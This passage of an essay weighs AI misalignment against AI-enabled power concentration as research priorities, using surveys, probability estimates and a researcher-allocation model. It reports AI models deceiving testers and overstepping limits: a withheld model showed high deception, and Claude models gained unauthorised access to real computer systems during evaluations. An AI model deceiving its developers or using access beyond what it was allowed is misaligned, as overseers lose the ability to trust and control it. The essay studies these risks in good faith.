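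One reader replied that the power of the technology is enough to justify worry. The reader thought a starting probability of 50% for catastrophe might not be unreasonable if people may build machines more powerful than themselves within a century. That may be right about AI in general, but it isn't a reason to worry more about misalignment than about power concentration, since a machine that powerful would also be dangerous if it obeyed its owner. Garfinkel said his argument applies poorly to people who find the existing arguments close to decisive, and Yudkowsky is presumably one of them.

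Garfinkel had expressed similar doubts in a 2020 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. He wanted the arguments "much more sussed out" before he would encourage people to leave other good work for AI. This supports the critics a little, because it suggests that people prioritised AI risk before the arguments for it had been analysed well enough. But the AI systems he had in mind in 2022 were programs that learned to play video games, and researchers now have much better systems to study.

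### Evidence from recent AI systems

The behaviour of AI systems is the best candidate for independent evidence. Politics may explain why somebody decided to test a model for deception, but not why the model failed the test. Even a researcher who learned everything about AI risk from Yudkowsky can run the test and find no deception.

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI's head of safety systems explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what people had asked of it (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). OpenAI had a commercial reason to hope for a better result, which makes the finding more believable.

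Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were taking part in cybersecurity evaluations without their usual safeguards, and reached the internet because someone had set up the test environment wrongly. In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave a Claude model internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

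Anthropic blamed the incidents on poor security, but it also named two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Its letter to Congress, which it later walked back, instead attributed the incidents to the faulty set-up "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". The letter appears in a list of complaints that Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

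A third piece of evidence is more reassuring. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) questioned Anthropic's methods. But they agreed in October 2026 that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. The review gives some support to both sides, because the present danger seems small but the main reason for thinking so will disappear as models improve.

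A review like this may not be fully independent. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's own report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to the company to act as a check on it. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them.

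Those ties would tempt a reviewer to be kind to Anthropic. They give reviewers no reason to exaggerate misalignment, so they don't help a critic who thinks the field overrates it. That critic should care more about whether METR's reviewers learned which dangers to look for from the founders' successors. Some probably did, and their background could affect what they choose to review more than what they conclude.

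Secrecy is a further difficulty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could still publish its main conclusions. Even Ines has to take conclusions like these partly on trust, as Colin does with the founders.

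### Evidence that could rank the dangers

These findings are good evidence that misalignment happens, but much weaker evidence that it deserves priority, because people who put power concentration first also expect AI systems to misbehave sometimes. If incidents like these had a 90% chance of happening by now if misalignment deserves priority, and a 70% chance if it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is about 1.3, which would raise a starting probability of 25% to only 30%. The ratio could be far higher for the claim that AI systems can pursue aims nobody intended.

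An incident can also be evidence both for and against a priority. A deceptive model makes it more likely that people will lose control of AI, and it would serve a man like Dr Reeves poorly. Both facts favour putting misalignment first. But OpenAI found the problem and withheld the model, which is some evidence that developers can catch misalignment in time.

Revell (2026), in *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive named losing control over alignment and concentrating too much power. Naming both dangers doesn't show which is worse, even when an authority does it.

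Surveys come closer, because respondents can rate many dangers on one scale. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 experts to judge 24 kinds of risk using the Delphi method, in which participants typically see how the group answered and may revise their own answers. Power centralisation was among the five risks with the most severe expected harm over the next five years. The experts gave it more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 even if companies and governments made practical efforts to prevent one. The five did not include AI systems pursuing unintended goals under that name, but they did include "dangerous capabilities", which either a misaligned machine or a human user could use.

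This result favours the critics, but only slightly. The experts' definition of power centralisation included an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, which is much more common than a coup. A loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, and a danger that arrives in 2035 wouldn't count. If the result is one and a half times as likely when the claim is false as when it is true, it lowers someone's confidence from 40%, the lowest figure in the table's last column, to 31%.

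An even larger survey mostly reached people with no connection to the founders. Ananya Karanam describes how a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risks, so knowing a lot about AI doesn't by itself lead people to the founders' worries. But a permanent dictatorship can be an existential risk too, so the survey can't show whether researchers worry more about dictatorship or misalignment. The team also valued the answers as a record of researchers' perceptions, not as predictions.

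*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), by a writer who posts as nonplus, gives the most useful figure for a direct comparison. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. This is roughly an estimate of *q* in the earlier sum, where *p* was the chance that the builders can't control a superintelligence. Misalignment is then the more likely disaster when *p* is greater than (1 − *p*) × 0.23, which is true when *p* is above about 19%.

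Someone who accepts that figure therefore only needs to ask whether the chance of losing control is above or below 19%. However, nonplus warns that the ranges are wide and rest largely on gut feeling. Routes led by the head of an AI company add up to only about 8%, mainly because the company's own government would have the motive and means to stop it. Most of the risk involves heads of government, whom a libertarian would be expected to distrust.

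Better evidence would require looking equally hard for both dangers. The same testers could check the same models for two failures, disobeying a legitimate operator and obeying an illegitimate one. If models often deceived their developers but refused to help with a mock coup, that would favour putting misalignment first, while the opposite result would favour power concentration. Researchers could also compare how early existing safeguards would catch each problem. OpenAI's own tests stopped GPT-6.1 Astra before its release, but Dr Reeves's machines would pass any test of whether they obeyed their developer.

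## Using the explanation to set research priorities

A funder who is 86% confident that misalignment deserves priority over power concentration still doesn't know how many researchers to fund on each problem. They could put misalignment first and give power concentration a third of the money, or almost none. The founders' history can help with this decision, though less than people on either side tend to assume.

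### What the history can justify

Suppose Colin now works for a foundation that funds AI safety research, and thinks it fairly likely that politics shaped the priorities of the field's founders. He can reasonably give less weight to the field's consensus and use the explanation to guess what the field has missed. If the founders distrusted political remedies and trusted markets, the gaps are probably in questions about laws and private companies. One such question is how to write contracts between AI companies and governments so that neither side gains too much influence. Libertarian programmers were unlikely to spend much time on government procurement, but 80,000 Hours includes such contracts in its list of things people could work on now.

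Rose Hadshar, who wrote the organisation's profile of the problem, points to another gap in *New 80k problem profile*. She says AI might help powerful people stop everyone else from understanding what is happening and organising against it, but she found surprisingly little analysis of how this could work. She hoped she had missed it.

Gaps like these are a good reason to spend some money on exploration. As of September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of one public grant round on AI-enabled power concentration, worth $4 million, though more money was available privately. According to Transformer, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) had given over $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. Colin could pay a few people for two years to find out whether anything useful can be done, and he would lose little if they found nothing. He could decide beforehand what result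 would make him stop.

The history doesn't justify Colin in dropping misalignment as a priority or skipping the arguments about it. If an applicant explains why some training method would give a model hidden goals, he has to find a flaw in the explanation, or find someone who can, before he turns the application down.

### Ninety-five researchers and five

Suppose a field has 100 researchers, with 95 working on misalignment and 5 on power concentration. To decide where the next researcher should go, Colin divides 100 points of importance between the two problems according to how likely and how bad each danger is. He assumes for now that research reduces both dangers equally well.

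He also needs to know how quickly returns diminish as more people join. The first researchers on a problem usually take the most promising projects, so later ones add less. A common assumption is that the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of people, so every doubling adds the same amount. Going from 5 researchers to 10 then achieves as much as going from 50 to 100, if the problems are equally important. According to *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research*, this is often a reasonable first approximation for a whole field. Cotton-Barratt says in *Areas of endeavour* that the expected benefits of work on a single problem of unknown difficulty often follow roughly the same pattern.

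On this assumption, the value of one more person is approximately:

importance of the problem ÷ number of people already working on it

| Importance of misalignment and power concentration | Value of one more person on misalignment | Value of one more person on power concentration | Best split of 100 researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 40 | 0.63 | 8 | 60 and 40 |
| 90 and 10 | 0.95 | 2 | 90 and 10 |
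| 95 and 5 | 1 | 1 | 95 and 5 |

Even if Colin thinks misalignment is nine times as important, he should send the next person to power concentration. The existing split is right only if power concentration has 5% of the importance. So a defender who says misalignment comes first and a critic who says it gets too large a share can both be right.

However, the advantage shrinks as people move. At 90 to 10, it disappears once five people have switched, so the other 90 should stay where they are. The formula also doesn't support abandoning work on misalignment. If only five people were left working on it, one more would be worth 12 if its importance were 60, and 2 even if its importance were 10.

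The formula is crude. The value it assigns to one more person grows without limit as the number already working on a topic approaches zero, so any topic that nobody studies, even a silly one, can look urgent unless Colin judges its importance carefully. Some work, such as audits for hidden loyalties, also belongs in both columns.

The first few people may also achieve less than the formula implies. Feng argues that some work has S-shaped returns, with progress that is slow at first and much faster after a tipping point. In his example, funders of meat substitutes who looked only at neglectedness might pull out before the fast stage. Power concentration could be similar. In a comment on Hadshar's post, a Coefficient Giving staff member predicted "rough going for the first 50 people". If that is right, a sixth researcher working alone may add little, and Colin should consider paying for a group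 large enough to get through the slow stage.

### Knowledge or inheritance

Colin might worry that the 95 know something he doesn't. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* points out that other funders may have avoided a cause because they learned that it is unimportant or that little can be done about it. The ideal is to find causes that others neglect for reasons unrelated to how much good the work would do. The founders' politics would be such a reason, so the history affects his calculation.

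Suppose the 95 may have hidden knowledge that research on power concentration achieves only a twentieth of what Colin assumed. If they do, and the importance of misalignment and power concentration is 60 to 40, the value of one more person on power concentration falls from 8 to 0.4. The next researcher should then work on misalignment, where the value is 0.63. If the field merely inherited the split, the value of one more person on power concentration is still 8. At even odds between the two explanations, the average is 4.2, far above 0.63. Colin would have to be about 97% sure that the split reflects hidden knowledge before he preferred misalignment.

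At 90 to 10, he would need to be only about 55% sure. The argument about the founders could therefore change his decision if he thinks misalignment is much more important. If he thinks the two dangers are comparable, the argument hardly matters, and he doesn't need to wait for historians to settle it.

If researchers had learned that power concentration was hopeless to work on, there should be some record of it, such as failed projects or papers explaining why people gave up. 80,000 Hours says that nobody knows yet what works, "because so few people have tried anything", which makes it unlikely that researchers privately know the work is hopeless.

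But there are explanations other than hidden knowledge and the founders' politics. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) gives a simpler reason for the organization's own change of emphasis. 80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the top problem since 2016, in a profile mainly about misalignment, and "more issues have come into view" as AI has advanced. Machines that could replace soldiers were a distant prospect in 2005, so people of any politics might have left the subject for later.

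Whether the split came from libertarianism, habit or timing hardly matters for Colin's purposes, because none of these explanations involves anyone examining the problem and finding it hopeless. So the critics can be right that the field should look at the problem again even if they are wrong about the founders' politics.

### How many people work on each problem

The invented split is fairly realistic. McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that about 600 full-time-equivalent staff worked on technical AI safety and 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. In 2022 he had estimated 300 and 100. He looked at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn and published work, then made an intuitive guess.

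The true numbers may be much higher. One reader noticed that McAleese kept raising his figures for earlier years, and suggested the real total might be 50% to 100% above his estimate. Another was surprised that he counted so few technical safety researchers at Anthropic (40) and Google DeepMind (30). The technical side had also been growing by about 21% a year, so it is probably larger now than in September 2025.

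80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* says that about 1,000 people do research on alignment and control and "only tens" focus directly on AI-enabled power concentration. The 1,000 is based on McAleese's total, so it isn't an independent estimate. It is also too high for this comparison, since nearly half of the people he counted work on policy and advocacy, including 50 at the European AI Office. It makes more sense to compare the 600 technical staff with the few dozen people working on power concentration. If a few dozen means 36, the people working on power concentration make up about 6% of the two groups combined.

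That figure leaves out many people who oppose concentrated power in general, such as competition lawyers, judges and investigative journalists. Colin should count them to the extent that their work would stop someone like Dr Reeves. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar called such work relevant but doubted it would be enough. For example, competition law won't lead anyone to check whether a military AI system has a secret loyalty.

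Hadshar also said that power concentration could be a hundredth as important as preventing extinction from AI and still be competitive, because so few people work on it. With logarithmic returns, that would require a hundred times as many people to work on preventing extinction as on power concentration. With 600 people on the former and 36 on the latter, power concentration would need to be at least about a seventeenth as important. That is still a low threshold, but a hundredth seems too low.

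### What 80,000 Hours advises

In June 2025, 80,000 Hours added AI-enabled power grabs near the top of its list of problems. It said they might be even more important for people to consider than AI takeover because so few people worked on them. It also said that the problem might look less pressing once more people had studied it, or might add little if people dealt with the other problems on the list. Its later guide ranks loss of control of AI first, power concentration second and engineered pandemics third, but describes the three as "nearly tied".

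80,000 Hours advises most people not to switch to power concentration yet, even though the formula implies that the next person would be worth several times more there. There are few jobs, and no projects it feels confident about directing lots of people towards. The work could also backfire. The formula assumes that every extra researcher helps at least a little, but a careless one could make things worse.

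Publishing a detailed account of how a small group could use AI to seize a country may give such a group the idea. Loud warnings that everyone is plotting to seize power could persuade a nervous leader to do it first. People who stand to gain from concentrated power may organise against the safeguards once they hear about them.

Some safeguards also move the danger from one group to another. Closer government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for a chief executive to seize power but easier for an official, and Reeves ran a government project. Even audits for secret loyalties have this drawback. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that they could weaken companies as a check on the state, because a well-meaning company might want a hidden way to switch off its systems if a government misused them. (It would be hard to write a rule that allowed only well-meaning companies to do this.)

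A further objection is that concentrated power might reduce the risk of misalignment, because an AI developer with no rivals would be under less pressure to skimp on safety. 80,000 Hours replies that the struggle to become that developer could make everyone more reckless, and says it isn't clear which effect is larger. A funder who cares about both dangers should therefore ask how each project on power concentration would affect the race between companies.

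This advice leaves room for people well placed to work on power concentration, and 80,000 Hours says that doing so is pretty likely to be their best option. The Coefficient Giving staff member who commented on Hadshar's post went further, saying the risk seemed at least as great as that of AI takeover and that the community's historical focus on misalignment might not have held up. The commenter hoped that ten times as many people would be usefully working on power concentration by 2027, and invited people with plans to apply for funding to change careers. That increase, from 36 people to 360, would be the right number beside 600 technical staff if power concentration had 37.5% of the combined importance.

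80,000 Hours and the commenter reconsidered the priority without mentioning the founders' politics. They looked at the dangers and at how many people were working on each, which is much easier than finding out what someone believed in 2001.

### Choosing reviewers in an insular field

80,000 Hours isn't an outside reviewer, though, because the people correcting the field's priorities belong to much the same circle as those who spread them. Hadshar works at Forethought, and William MacAskill helped to found both Forethought and 80,000 Hours.

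Transformer describes this insularity as a general problem in AI safety. A small group of donors with ties to effective altruism funds much of the research and training outside AI companies, and researchers in the San Francisco area often have friends and partners at the companies they study. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so even this criticism of the network came from inside it.

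A few people can then have a large effect on what everyone studies. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, recently attracted many newcomers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called this misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Language researchers at universities complained that the newcomers kept rediscovering existing methods. Transformer also cites a paper that compares research on AI scheming with the ape language research of 50 years ago, in which enthusiastic scientists read too much into what the animals did.

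The AI researcher David Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual academic venues. One answer was, "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." This is efficient, but researchers who work this way don't hear from people who would have asked about something else.

The insularity also had good causes. Until recently, most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe", so a researcher who had waited for their approval might never have started. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to review a paper, which is a long time in AI, and some overworked reviewers have ChatGPT write their reviews. Colin would gain little by sending every proposal through an ordinary journal.

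He would gain more by asking a few outsiders about the subjects the field is most likely to have neglected. A political scientist who studies coups is an obvious choice. 80,000 Hours cites one, Naunihal Singh, who argues that plotters can win by preventing everyone else from coordinating against them. Sixty soldiers removed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967. Someone who knows this research would say that Reeves may only need enough robots to convince the army that resistance is pointless. If so, the danger could arrive sooner than a programmer would expect if he assumed that Reeves needed enough robots to defeat the army.

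This reviewer is useful because of what she knows about coups, whatever her politics. Colin should also choose someone who doesn't depend on his foundation for her next grant, so that she is free to tell him that the subject is a waste of money.

### How this goes wrong

Some people examine the history of only the priorities they already dislike. They can describe the extropian mailing list in detail but have never asked why they themselves worry about chief executives. Someone who favours work on power concentration should be able to write a similar history of that priority. It would mention that Hadshar told 80,000 Hours she wrote her profile about power concentration rather than coups partly because she thought a duller subject would cause fewer political fights. Her choice was probably sensible, but it meant that politics influenced how the field describes the problem, and a critic would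 certainly have noticed a similar choice by Yudkowsky.

Another mistake is to assume that a politically diverse panel must be accurate. Suppose a libertarian gives power concentration 5 points of importance out of 100, a socialist gives it 75, and the right answer is 10. Their average is 40, much further from the right answer than the libertarian's 5. Biases cancel out only if they are about equally strong in opposite directions, and nobody can tell whether they are without examining the dangers themselves. The panel might also share a blind spot that has nothing to do with politics, especially if everyone on it is a computer scientist. This mistake is easy to spot when a report describes the panel's balance at length but gives hardly any of the panel's reasons. A mixed panel is still worth having because its members will probably think of more questions, though someone still has to answer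 them.

Defenders make the opposite mistake when they use the charge of genetic fallacy to end a review. A critic who says that the founders may have overlooked something, and asks for a fresh comparison, has not committed the fallacy, because they have drawn no conclusion about which danger is greater. The defender should be able to say who last compared the two dangers, when, and what they found. If nobody can, the review should go ahead.
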